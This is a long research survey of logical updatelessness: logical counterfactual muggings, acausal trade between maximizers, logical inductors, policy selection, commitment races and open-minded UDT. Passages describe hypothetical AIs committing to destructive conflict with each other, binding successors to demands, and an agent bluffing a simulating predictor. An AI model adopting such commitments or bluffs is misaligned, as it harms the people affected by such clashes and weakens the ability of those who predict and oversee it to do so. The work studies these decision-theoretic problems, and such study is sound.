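The workshop notes compare caring about all universes that mathematics allows with caring about a possible "level 5" made up of logically inconsistent theories. They call the first "Tegmark level 4", after the physicist Max Tegmark's theory that every mathematical structure is real. Keeping the weight as a form of caring means caring about worlds that even Tegmark's theory does not include.

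A more modest defence is that the weights are part of a pretence. In the comments on *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, its author says that an agent uncertain about logic needs to treat something that logic fixes as if it were chosen at random, so that it has a manageable distribution to reason with. This explains how an agent can calculate with impossible worlds without believing in them, but not why it should give up $10 for the sake of the pretence once the pretence is over.

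The same post reports an argument by Garrabrant that would supply a reason. An agent that seems to have proved that the digit is even may be a simulated copy whose logic Omega has tampered with, in which case paying earns the real agent its prize. Since the agent can't tell whether this has happened, Garrabrant advises against assigning probabilities to the two cases and recommends following the policy one would have endorsed beforehand. If the agent takes the tampering seriously, the beneficiary may be real, and the objection about structures no longer applies. But then the agent is unsure of its arithmetic rather than trading with someone it knows to be impossible.

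### Are the weights arbitrary?

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes a logical prior as the creator's "arbitrary" degrees of caring about mathematics, like its arbitrary degrees of caring about possible physical worlds. The customary rule for physical worlds is to favour simple ones. That rule doesn't carry over well to logic, because "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" are equally simple. Long statements aren't necessarily less likely either. One that joins many claims with "and" should get a low probability, but one that joins them with "or" should get a high one.

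The stakes determine how much the arbitrariness of the weight matters. In Nesov's game, paying $100 for the $10,000 prize is worthwhile if the odd world gets a weight above 1/101, and hardly any sensible prior would fall below that. Wei Dai's paperclip maximizer prefers a mutual handover to none if it gives the even digit a weight above about one ten-billionth.

Less lopsided trades are far more sensitive to the logical prior. If each universe can hold 10 of what its controller wants or 12 of what the other side wants, and both sides share a prior, a full exchange benefits both only when the weight on an even digit is between 45.5% and 54.5%. Suppose the trade depends on the first digit of Garrabrant's tower, with Benford's weights, and the paperclip maximizer has control if the digit is odd. A full exchange would cut its expected paperclips from 6.1 to 4.7. Both sides still gain if it hands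 over two thirds of its universe and the staples maximizer hands over everything. The paperclip maximizer can then expect 6.7 paperclips, and the staples maximizer 4.9 staples instead of 3.9. The logical prior thus determines how much weight goods in each world get, and two parties that use different priors will disagree about the terms of the trade.

People also disagree about whether priors are merely a matter of choice. *In defense of open minded UDT* has an imaginary interlocutor who holds that priors are subjective and that an agent can only trust its own. A participant in the discussion was unsure of this, and thought that part of philosophy's work is to find out what our priors are and whether they should meet any standards. Benson-Tilsen worries that what counts as a good thin prior may depend partly on human judgment, in which case it couldn't be defined purely mathematically. A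 commenter agreed but thought a prior that is "not actively bad" should be achievable even if a correct one is not.

That would probably be enough for a single agent in Nesov's game. Two traders need more, because two sensible priors can still give the same universe weights that are too far apart for a deal.

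## What does logical induction imply for these deals?

Two parties that build their logical priors by hand may never agree on the odds. With logical induction, an agent learns the odds from the mathematics it has already worked out, so different agents might reach similar odds for the same uncomputed digit. *Logical Induction* sets a test for procedures that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, gives an algorithm that passes it, and proves that any procedure that passes has many other good properties.

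### A market in mathematical statements

The paper treats an agent's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent gives a statement a probability of 50% on day n, it must buy or sell shares in that statement for 50 cents that day. A theorem prover slowly proves the theorems of a theory, such as Peano arithmetic, and the agent tries to set sensible prices before the proofs arrive.

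The agent bets against programs called traders. Each day, a trader reads all the prices so far and places its orders. It must do this in polynomial time, so on day n it may run for, say, n¹⁰ steps but not 2ⁿ. That is enough time to find many patterns in mathematics, but not always enough to calculate any given digit of pi.

A trader's success depends on what its cash and shares would be worth in each world the prover has not yet ruled out, meaning each assignment of true and false to all statements that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with every theorem released so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all time, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

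Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover releases the theorem on day 100, the trader has spent $50 by then, which is the most it ever has at risk. After that it gains 50 cents a day forever, so these prices fail the test. A trader can also succeed without knowing any mathematics. If a statement costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents, and the pair is worth $1 in every world.

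The seller of a 60-cent ticket on a theorem failed a stricter test than this one. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that only an agent that knows every theorem can pass the stricter, traditional test. A logical inductor may sell the ticket and lose money, but it can't go on losing forever to an efficient trader that risks only a limited amount.

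Until the prover settles a digit of pi, the worlds that count include some where that digit is wrong. These impossible worlds play much the same role as Pettigrew's personally possible worlds. So a logical inductor gives impossible worlds a temporary role.

A commenter under Yuan's post explained that the algorithm combines all the polynomial-time traders into one large trader and looks for prices at which this trader wants to buy and sell nothing. If the large trader makes no profit, neither does any trader inside it. Such prices always exist because a trader's orders must change continuously as prices change. Without this rule, no price would work for a statement that is true only if its own price is below 50 cents, since a trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other. The rule lets an inductor set sensible prices for statements about its own prices, which helps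 agents whose choices depend on predictions of those choices. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

### What happens to the price of a digit

The price of every statement eventually settles. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The price of a theorem settles at $1, because otherwise a trader could keep buying shares in it for less than that after the proof appeared, and the price of a refutable statement settles at zero. Peano arithmetic can prove whether any given digit of pi is odd or even, so the price of "the digit is odd" always settles at either $1 or zero.

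Before then, the price depends on how hard the digit is to predict. *Logical Induction* considers digits of pi whose positions grow so fast that nobody could calculate more than the first few. It assumes that no efficient method can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than one in ten. The price of "this digit is a 7" then approaches 10 cents as the positions grow. If it stayed at 8 cents, a trader that kept buying would gain 2 cents a share on average. By the same theorem, the price of "this digit is odd" approaches 50 cents if the parities are equally unpredictable. For a series of huge numbers whose first digits follow Benford's law with no other pattern, the prices approach the probabilities given by that law.

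This partly solves the problem of conflicting priors. Two logical inductors may start with very different prices, but if the digits look patternless to both, their prices approach the same odds. However, the theorem applies to a long series of digits and gives no useful limit on how long agreement takes. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on finitely many days, so the theory allows one to price "the millionth digit is odd" at 99 cents on the one day when a deal depends on it.

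An inductor can also predict what agents will do. If a series of true statements is easy to write down but hard to prove, the inductor's prices for them approach $1 long before anyone finds the proofs. "Agent number n pays in game number n" could be such a series, so an inductor could learn that agents of a certain design always pay, even without time to simulate each one.

### Conditioning on the wrong digit

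To make a trade, an agent needs odds on the digit and a prediction of what its partner would do. Conditional prices seem to supply the prediction. The conditional price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. *Logical Induction* proves that the prices conditional on B form a logical inductor for the theory with B added as an axiom.

Suppose the paperclip maximizer uses an inductor that has not yet computed the millionth digit. "The digit is even" costs 50 cents, and "the digit is even and the staples maximizer hands over its universe" costs 45 cents. If the digit is even, the paperclip maximizer can then expect its partner to cooperate with 90% probability. It doesn't have to edit anyone's program, because an even digit is still an open possibility.

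If the digit is odd, the theorem guarantees nothing useful, because Peano arithmetic is inconsistent with the digit being even. As the price of "the digit is even" falls towards zero, the conditional probability becomes one tiny price divided by another. If that price is a tenth of a cent, an error of a twentieth of a cent in the other price changes the answer by 50 percentage points. When the price reaches exactly zero, the paper's definition sets every conditional probability to 1, including both the probability that the staples maximizer hands over its universe and the probability that it keeps it.

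*Logical Induction* lists getting sensible answers to counterlogical questions as an open problem, but it gives some reason for optimism. An inductor that has not yet seen a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem must assign probabilities that allow for the theorem being false, and if the proof takes a long time to appear, those probabilities are probably reasonable. So the best time to ask an inductor about an impossible partner is before it learns that the partner is impossible.

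### Why the latest prices lead to refusal

In Nesov's game, a policy of paying is worth 10,000q − 100(1 − q) dollars, where q is now the price of "the digit is odd" as a fraction of a dollar. The policy is worth the usual $4,950 at 50 cents, $910 at 10 cents, and $1 at one cent, and it loses about $90 at a tenth of a cent. Because the digit is even, q falls toward zero as trading continues, and an agent that uses its latest prices refuses to pay once q is below about one cent.

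Ignoring Omega's announcement doesn't help, because the prices already reflect the answer. Even an agent that chooses a whole policy will refuse if it uses these prices to evaluate policies.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar difficulty with a predictor that is much more powerful than the agent but doesn't know one bit that the agent knows. The agent can take 5 or 10. It also gets a large reward if the bit is 1 and the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. Suppose the reward is 1,000 and each value of the bit is equally likely. An agent that takes the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1 gets an average of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1,010 = 507.5, while an agent that always takes the 10 gets 10. But an agent that already knows the bit is 0 has no reason to take the 5.

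Experience won't necessarily correct this. In a related game from the same post, the predictor rewards an agent it expects to take the 5. If the agent nearly always takes the 5, its rare experiments with the 10 earn more, because one unusual choice barely affects the forecast. The agent learns to take the 10 and loses the reward.

### Letting early prices choose a program

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses old prices to decide what to do with new ones:

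1. Run the market to an early stage, f(n), which comes long before stage n.
2. Draw up a list of policies. Each policy is a program that takes the prices at stage n as input and returns an action.
3. Use the prices at stage f(n) to estimate how well the agent would do with each policy, and choose the best. Occasionally make a random choice instead, so that the market can learn what other policies lead to.
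4. Run the market to stage n, give its prices to the chosen program, and take the action that the program returns.

This resembles UDT1.5, but the weights come from a market instead of a list of theories. Suppose f(n) is 1,000, n is 1,000,000, and the market needs 50,000 stages to work out the digit. At stage 1,000, "the digit is odd" costs about 50 cents, so the agent chooses a program that pays. At stage 1,000,000, the price shows that the digit is even, and the program pays anyway. If the market needs only 500 stages, the price at stage 1,000 already shows that the digit is even, so the agent chooses to refuse. Over a long series of such games, the agent learns to pay exactly when the market has not worked out the digit by stage f(n).

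If f grows more slowly, the agent pays on easier digits, but Demski warns that it must also "accept crazier possibilities". A market stopped before its prices reflected multiplication would let the agent pay if 17 × 19 is 323, but those prices might also be badly wrong about what the programs on the list do. Demski considers this a real trade-off and offers no rule for choosing f. He calls the method a dirty trick but says it solves more problems than competing methods.

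The early market must evaluate programs that will read the prices of a much later market. To make this possible, Demski assumes that traders can use exponential time. This assumption is less demanding than it sounds because, according to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a polynomial-time inductor's prices on certain increasingly widely spaced days already form an exponential-time inductor.

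The list of policies also has to grow slowly. When there are many policies, the one with the highest estimate may rank first only because the market overrates it. If the list is short enough for a trader to find all the policies near the top, the trader can profit by betting that they are overrated, and its bets correct the prices.

### Two parties that choose early

Policy selection also makes it easier for a weaker party to predict a stronger one. Demski considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the player. The predictor fills the closed box if it thinks the player is at least 95% likely to take only that box. A player that acts on its latest prices can calculate whether the box is full, so it takes both boxes, and the predictor learns to expect this. If the player instead chooses its policy at an early stage, the predictor only needs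 enough computing power to follow that early choice. The player therefore does best with a policy of taking only the closed box.

Before the market's prices settle on what either maximizer will do, they can also imply that the two choices are correlated. This correlation disappears once both choices are settled. Suppose the early prices imply a 90% probability that the staples maximizer hands over its universe if the paperclip maximizer would hand over its own, and 10% if the paperclip maximizer would keep it. With even odds on the digit, a policy of handing over yields an expected 0.5 × 0.9 × 10²⁰ = 4.5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips, while keeping control yields about 5 × 10¹⁸.

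Demski doesn't know how two agents of this kind would play an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. He thinks each might cooperate with a slightly higher probability than it expects from the other. This would push both towards full cooperation, although each could gain by cooperating slightly less.

He also expects the outcome to change a lot if the two agents use different versions of f. That could easily ruin a deal over a digit of pi. Suppose the paperclip maximizer chooses its policy at stage 1,000, the digit becomes known at stage 50,000, and the staples maximizer chooses its policy at stage 100,000. In the world with an even digit, the staples maximizer would already know it had won before choosing its policy, so it would keep its universe.

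Another of Demski's examples resembles Armstrong's example of a person who might have been born with different values. Someone builds an agent and runs it only after confirming that it would plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but prefers it to never having existed. If the early market's prices leave open whether the agent exists, the agent chooses a policy of planting them. But if the agent's axioms or senses reveal its existence from the start, those prices already reflect it, and the agent has no reason to plant anything. The same would be true of a paperclip maximizer that exists only because the digit is odd.

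Policy selection fails on the Troll Bridge problem, in which a troll blows up a bridge if and only if the agent crosses it as a random experiment. The agent eventually convinces itself, by an argument based on Löb's theorem, that crossing is always bad, and choosing a slower f only delays this.

In Demski's view, an agent's account of what would happen if it acted differently depends on its level of computing power, and no account is uniquely correct. The parties to a trade then don't need to edit a digit of pi, but the terms of the trade depend on how much computing they had done when they chose.

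### An inductor that already knows the digit

Someone might try to keep an agent ignorant by never showing it any theorems, instead of stopping its market early. A universal inductor, which is a logical inductor with no theorem prover, works this way. Its prices form a proper probability distribution at every stage. To reason about arithmetic, the agent conditions the inductor on the theorems of arithmetic.

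The post *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this doesn't keep out the digits of pi. A short program can generate all of them. A sequence that matches pi for a very long time and then differs takes a longer description, so a powerful universal inductor gives it a much lower probability. The inductor can therefore predict the next digits without any information linking the sequence to arithmetic.

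*Doubts about Updatelessness* discusses what such an inductor would do in a logical mugging that depends on a distant binary digit of pi. If the digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If the digit is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid the $1 had the digit been 0. The agent has seen a long opening stretch of pi's digits and uses the prices that the inductor would reach after unlimited running time, so it is nearly sure of the digit's value before it chooses a policy.

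Suppose the agent is 99% sure. If it expects a 1, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $2 − 0.01 × $1 = $1.97, so it adopts the policy. If it expects a 0, the policy is worth 0.01 × $2 − 0.99 × $1 = −$0.97, so it refuses. The agent is therefore willing to pay only in worlds that it thinks are unreal.

If Omega bases its decision on this policy, the agent collects $2 when the digit is 1 and loses nothing when it is 0. If 0 and 1 are equally common, it averages about $1 a game, while an agent that always pays averages 50 cents. The agent reasons that if it sees a 0 where it expects a 1, it must be inside Omega's simulation, where paying loses it no real money.

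To defeat this bluff, Omega would have to falsify the simulated agent's calculations too.

### Why the edit has no clean version

According to the post, this edit is especially hard in a universal inductor, because its traders use every efficient way of finding a pattern. Some calculate pi by well-known methods and others by methods that nobody has discovered. Some work on encrypted data, some estimate the digits by random sampling, and some check their own work and report an error if anyone has tampered with it. One group could encode the digits of pi in the price of an obscure statement, where other traders could read them. To make a false digit convincing, Omega would have to falsify everything connected with it, then everything connected with that, and eventually all of mathematics.

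Omega could instead change only the most obvious calculations of pi. The agent would then have strange, partly falsified prices. If it knew in advance which calculations Omega would change, it could rewrite itself to pay whenever it noticed those changes. This works only if Omega simulates the rewritten agent. The agent gets nothing if Omega instead reasons that, if the digit were 0, the agent would have found this out before the game and rewritten itself to refuse.

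The post then compares two inductors when the digit is really 1. Omega edits both to see what they would do if the digit were 0. In inductor A, most of the influence belongs to traders that calculate pi in ways the edit misses, so A still expects a 1, adopts the policy of paying and wins the prize. In inductor B, most of the influence belongs to traders that the edit changes, so B now expects a 0, refuses and gets nothing. Both have the same opinion about the real digit, but Omega rewards only A because of how A's traders calculate it.

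The post concludes that the game is unfair and that counterlogicals don't exist. It compares Omega's edit to judging someone by what they would do if convinced that the moon was about to hit the Earth. A person can't be expected to choose a policy that works well after someone else has replaced their beliefs. This is a good argument against any deal that depends on editing the agent's mind, but it is less persuasive as a general claim about logical muggings, because Omega may be able to make its prediction without an edit.

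### When it pays to look first

*Doubts about Updatelessness* also questions the claim that an agent should avoid learning things before it chooses a policy. In its example, the mugging depends on a random bit, with the same stakes of $2 and $1. The agent can first look at an auxiliary bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the random bit 75% of the time.

An agent that always pays expects 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If the agent looks at the auxiliary bit first and sees a 1, a policy of paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25, so it adopts the policy. If it sees a 0, the policy is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so it refuses. Each case is equally likely, so an agent that looks first expects 0.5 × $1.25 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.625.

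This assumes that the auxiliary bit stays the same when Omega considers the other value of the main bit. If Omega instead sets both bits to 0, it sees the agent refuse, so it never pays the agent. The agent still loses $1 when the auxiliary bit really is 1 and the main bit 0, which happens one time in eight.

| Policy | Omega leaves the auxiliary bit alone | Omega sets it to 0 as well |
|---|---|---|
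| Always pay | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Look, and pay only if the auxiliary bit is 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The post generalises this to a rule that an agent should learn everything it can about the facts Omega will leave unchanged, and only then choose a policy for the facts Omega will vary. The proof adapts the standard result that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. The post acknowledges that the proof doesn't strictly cover logical inductors, because it relies on classical probability.

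Under this rule, an agent facing Garrabrant's tower of 2s should learn Benford's law before choosing, as long as Omega doesn't change that law. The agent would then pay, whereas with equal odds it would have refused. It should not use logarithms to find the actual digit, because Omega can't change the digit without changing that calculation. But many pieces of mathematics fall between these two, and the rule can't be used to sort them without knowing exactly what Omega changes.

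The post therefore doubts the usual argument from reflective consistency. An agent that learns only facts that Omega holds fixed has no reason to regret learning them, so it doesn't need to stay ignorant to be consistent. The post suggests that problems about logical updatelessness are about controlling what the predictor computes, rather than caring about mathematically impossible worlds. If so, the case for paying Omega depends on a real computation that responds to the agent's policy. The paperclip maximizer would need a similar reason to hand over its universe, but Wei Dai's problem doesn't specify that anyone is simulating the staples maximizer's side of the deal.

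### A mugging without tampering

A commenter objected that the post gave its agent too much knowledge. If a digit is far enough along, no efficient method can compute it, so a logical inductor can't predict it either.

This is correct for any agent with limited time. The post uses prices from the limit of unlimited computation, where every digit of pi is easy to compute. At a finite stage, the price of a hard digit can still be about 50 cents, and an agent that chooses its policy at that stage will pay, as in Demski's construction. The post acknowledges that policy selection can handle sufficiently hard cases, but doesn't consider this a principled solution.

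Another commenter described a mugging that involves no false digits. At first, nobody has enough computing power to learn anything about the parity of a certain digit of pi. Later, everybody can compute it. The game has two stages:

1. While the digit is still unknown, Omega estimates the probability that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. Call this probability p.
2. Once everyone can compute the digit, the agent may pay $1 if it is odd. If it is even, Omega tosses a coin that lands heads with probability p, and gives the agent $10 if it lands heads.

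At even odds, the agent expects to receive 0.5 × $10 × p from Omega. If Omega's estimate is correct, the agent also expects to pay 0.5 × $1 × p. The game is therefore worth $4.50 × p, or $4.50 to an agent that is sure to pay when the digit is odd.

Omega could be a logical inductor using ordinary conditional prices. It makes its estimate while an odd digit is still possible, so it doesn't have to simulate an agent with false beliefs about pi. This answers the complaint that every logical mugging rewards agents for how their traders calculate. It doesn't give an agent that has just computed an odd digit a reason to pay, since Omega has already fixed p and the $10 is no longer available.

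The bluff that worked in *Doubts about Updatelessness* fails here. An agent that waits until it knows the digit may be willing to pay only when the digit is even, in which case nobody will ask it to. But Omega's estimate is about the case where the digit is odd, and the agent would then know the digit is odd and refuse. Omega therefore sets p close to zero, and the agent gets almost nothing when the digit is even. A policy-selection agent can expect the full $4.50 if it chooses its policy before it can compute the digit and Omega can predict that choice.

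## How early should an agent fix its policy, and what does that cost?

An agent that chooses its policy before it can compute the digit is usually ignorant of much else too, including mathematics that would have helped it choose. Its policy can use later discoveries, but the agent must decide in advance how to use them.

### Handing control to a smarter self

Scott Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) compares an agent's earlier self setting policy for its later selves to a person directing a more capable AI. An agent that never wants to replace its own way of deciding can't have earlier and later selves that want different things. Garrabrant argues that it therefore needs a single centre of control for its whole life.

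Fixing a policy early is easy when it only has to cover ordinary observations. The early self lists what to do after each possible observation, and the later selves follow the matching line. If the agent will see ten coin tosses, the list has 1,024 lines, and the early self can check them all. The later selves will have seen more, but in the usual models they reason no better, so they can't improve the list.

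With mathematics, the later selves do reason better. The early self can't list a response to everything they might prove, because it doesn't yet know what they could prove or what would follow. It has to pick a program to do the later thinking and hand control to it. The part that controls the program's decisions must be simple enough for the early self to understand, yet the later self must use all its extra ability on the early self's behalf. In a logical mugging, the instruction "pay if Omega asks" is simple enough. But the later self also has to judge whether the stranger asking for $100 is Omega and whether this is the game the early self had in mind, and the early self can't check how well it will do that.

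One reader asked whether it would help if the weaker agent at least understood how the stronger one becomes strong. Garrabrant replied that some approaches to delegation need this understanding, while others treat the stronger agent as a black box.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out a further problem. An agent changes its mind through inference as well as observation, so the paper lets a policy depend on the agent's entire belief state. At any stage, though, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those prices would be far longer than any statement it has priced. The inductor therefore has no price for "my beliefs will be exactly these", which it would need to compare policies. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished fix adds rules for pricing these longer statements, so that each change in the inductor's beliefs counts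 as an observation.

### Why not learn everything and then decide?

Martín Soto, who worked on logical updatelessness with Demski, argued in 2024 that better engineering won't remove the difficulty. Suppose an agent could learn whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd. If its actions depend on the answer, it will do better wherever the answer is useful, but it can no longer cooperate with the version of itself that would have found the opposite answer. More generally, letting its actions depend on information helps an agent respond better to the world, but may also let others exploit its responses.

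Real agents seldom know their future in detail, but one that knew exactly what was coming could have both benefits. If the digit's only use were to answer a quiz show question, the agent could resolve to calculate it there, answer, and forget it. If the only danger were Omega's game, the agent could resolve to pay Omega and use the digit freely everywhere else.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to act on. Either its procedure for deciding depends on everything it has learned, and others can exploit that dependence, or it doesn't, and the agent has in effect fixed its policy beforehand. At some point the agent has to rely on a prior to decide which information its actions should depend on. Soto concludes that no rule gives the right answer for every prior, and that agents with different priors will differ on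 which information to act on.

### Chicken and the race to commit

The danger is easiest to see in Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or dare. With the payoffs in Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 0, the one who swerves gets −1, and each gets −10 if they crash. A driver who watches the other and swerves when necessary never crashes, but an opponent who knows this will always dare, so the careful driver gets −1. A driver known to dare whatever happens gets 0 against any attentive opponent.

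An agent therefore benefits from committing first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, explains that committing first means committing before learning what the other agent has committed to, which need not mean earlier in time. An agent can learn the other's commitment just by thinking about the other's incentives. Once it has worked out that the other driver will not yield, its best response is to swerve. So each agent has a motive to commit before thinking any further.

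Suppose each driver is 95% confident that the other will discover their commitment and swerve. Committing to dare then appears to be worth 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5, which is better than the −1 for swerving, so both commit and both get −10. With these payoffs, anyone who thinks the chance that the other driver won't swerve is below 10% will commit, and any two such drivers will crash.

Agents can commit themselves to a destructive conflict without any wish to bully. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each resolve to resist and punish bullies. They have slightly different ideas of a fair bargain, so each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and years later they are locked into a war. Going updateless is especially risky because it means making a great many commitments at once. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in 2026 by the Center on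 Long-Term Risk, describes a similar accident in which two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. The agenda proposes looking for conditional commitments that would make such clashes less harmful.

The paperclip and staples maximizers could ruin their trade in the same way. In the version with less extreme numbers, each side expects 5 without a deal and 6 with a full exchange. Suppose each side, before thinking about the other, resolves to hand over five sixths of its universe, and only to a partner that would hand over everything. Neither meets the other's condition, so there is no deal and each expects 5. They can't notice the clash and talk, as two ordinary traders might, because one of them is in power only if a digit of pi is different.

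### Does an updateless agent need to avoid learning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Soto's description of updateless agents as scared of information. In his view, updatelessness stops information from doing harm, because an updateless agent stays coordinated with its past and counterfactual selves whatever it learns and so has no need to remain ignorant. He allowed one exception, an agent that goes out of its way to punish others for having learned something, and he expected such an agent to lose by doing so.

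Soto agreed with this account of updatelessness and said he had caricatured it for a general audience. An updateless agent can read whatever it likes, but it still has to decide from its prior whether its actions will depend on what it reads, and it can decide badly. Two agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash, however much they both learn later. Soto had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would have priors that let them coordinate.

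This seems right for single agents, but how several of them would coordinate remains in dispute. Yudkowsky's answer to commitment races uses the Ultimatum game, in which two players split $10 and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Suppose one player considers $5 fair and the other demands $6. The first agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 and gains nothing by demanding more than $5. The first player responds this way however early the other commits, so committing first gives no advantage.

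If Yudkowsky accepts with probability 5/6, he expects to receive $4 × 5/6 = $3.33, and on average $1.67 of the $10 goes to nobody. That loss is reasonable if it discourages a player who was only trying to get more. But a player who sincerely considers $6 fair, or who committed to demanding it without considering policies like Yudkowsky's, will keep demanding it, and the loss will recur. Wei Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, did not know how to extend Yudkowsky's reasoning from this game to a general decision theory. Yudkowsky replied that he had been describing properties a solution should have and could not derive one from first principles.

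Another reader doubted that updateless agents could race, because an agent that calculates its decision only discovers what the decision was always going to be. Soto answered that neither agent knows the result while still calculating. If an agent believes that its aggression makes the other more likely to yield, it may act on that belief before further thought can correct it.

Soto thinks greater intelligence may not help much, because the other players would also be more intelligent and so harder to deal with. As a Go program improves, it becomes more likely to beat a human but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. He thinks it is unlikely (below 50%) that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness and reason from similar enough states of ignorance to trade acausally with all kinds of partners.

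### Updating on computations but not on observations

A reader of Soto's argument proposed a compromise in which the agent updates on whatever it computes but stays updateless about what it observes. This agent would still pay in ordinary counterfactual mugging and cooperate with agents that predict it. Because it would always act on its best reasoning, a hasty early commitment could not bind it once it had thought more carefully. A review of *In defense of open minded UDT* similarly recommends that agents rely on a prior about physics but learn freely about logic.

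In logical counterfactual mugging, an agent that follows the compromise refuses to pay once it has computed an even digit, so it forgoes the expected $4,950 in Nesov's game. It also keeps its universe in Wei Dai's problem. The reader who proposed the compromise accepted the loss in such games, doubting that they are common, and added that an agent that expected one could build another agent to pay on its behalf.

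Soto thought that bargaining between several agents might often have the structure of a logical mugging, even if nobody meets Omega. An agent would also have to build its substitute before it had thought much, so it might build a bad one. The compromise is safest if everyone adopts it. Otherwise, an agent that updates on computations may resemble the careful driver in Chicken, who swerves after working out that the opponent won't yield. The reader asked for a realistic bargaining case in which logical updatelessness helps, but the exchange ended without one.

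Soto also questioned whether the two kinds of information can be separated. He cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that there is a sharp line between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on how the world is. The reader replied that a designer can draw the line by giving the agent a prior over universes and a channel for observations. Whatever arrives through the channel is an observation, and whatever the agent works out internally is a computation. Agents could discuss borderline cases with one another. Someone else added that unlimited computing power would reveal every digit of pi but not how an unseen coin had landed.

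The channel gives a usable definition, but whether a deal holds then depends on odd details. Wei Dai's paperclip maximizer checks the millionth digit with a calculator. If the calculator is a separate device, the maximizer should still hand over its universe, because the display is an observation. If the calculator is part of the maximizer's mind, it should keep its universe, because the same result is a computation. The compromise also leaves some motive to avoid thinking. An agent that expects Nesov's game and can't bind itself does better to leave the digit uncomputed, provided that Omega judges it by what it would do in that state.

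### Revising the prior without updating on everything

Full updatelessness also has problems. *In defense of open minded UDT*, by Demski, imagines that Omega asks for the same payment every week, always based on the same coin toss. An updateless agent has the same reason to pay each time, so after two years it has paid $10,400 for the sake of a result that never happened. Demski suspects that many people would lose patience with this, and sooner if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

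A strange prior can also make an updateless agent refuse to pay. In another of Demski's examples, the prior gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings. An updateless agent with this prior refuses them even when it is certain that it is on Earth. Agents need broad priors in order to learn, and a broad prior is likely to include worlds like this. Demski therefore considers a requirement he calls Eventual Learning, under which the agent acts on a prior that lags behind its current knowledge but eventually takes in every fact. Such an agent would pay Omega for a while and then stop. He uses this requirement to illustrate what updatelessness lacks, but does not endorse it as a rule of rationality.

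Open-minded updatelessness lets the prior change for a narrower reason. In Macé and colleagues' version, an agent revises its prior when it thinks of a possibility that had never occurred to it. It works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of this possibility then, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior.

They illustrate this with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor that moves first. Alice's policy is to dare whatever happens, since she expects the predictor to foresee this and swerve, but the predictor dares. She then realizes that some predictors may be crazy and dare regardless of her policy. A closed-minded agent would dare anyway, as if it had never had the thought. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to a crazy predictor before the game. Always daring is worth −10 times that probability,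 and a policy of swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, so she swerves if the probability is above 10%. An ordinary updating agent would also treat the predictor's move as evidence that it is crazy, but Alice only changes the range of possibilities she considers.

A sane predictor can exploit this by daring to make Alice consider that it might be crazy, and she then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues consider a variant in which she returns to her old plan whenever revising it would let someone exploit her in this way. But she then crashes into the crazy predictors, which she now thinks she should have taken seriously. They show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that is best under its revised prior, and they prefer the exploitable version.

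They leave logical uncertainty to future work, but the idea would affect deals over mathematics. An agent that proves that a digit is even has not thought of a new possibility, because it already allowed for an even digit, so it should keep its prior and pay. Benford's law, by contrast, may be a new idea to an agent that faces Garrabrant's tower of 2s, and such an agent could revise its prior and pay. But using logarithms to find a leading digit may also be a new idea, and it reveals the answer.

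Soto regards open-mindedness as a way to choose better partial commitments, but thinks the trade-off remains. A commenter replied that an agent with a specific reason to expect harm from staying open-minded can bind itself for that reason, and that assuming the harm without such a reason would be arbitrary.

### Letting the possibilities bargain

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) makes a more concrete proposal. It divides the agent's prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a bargain. If they can't agree, the agent acts as an ordinary updating agent would. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback, so no hypothesis ends up worse off than it would under updating.

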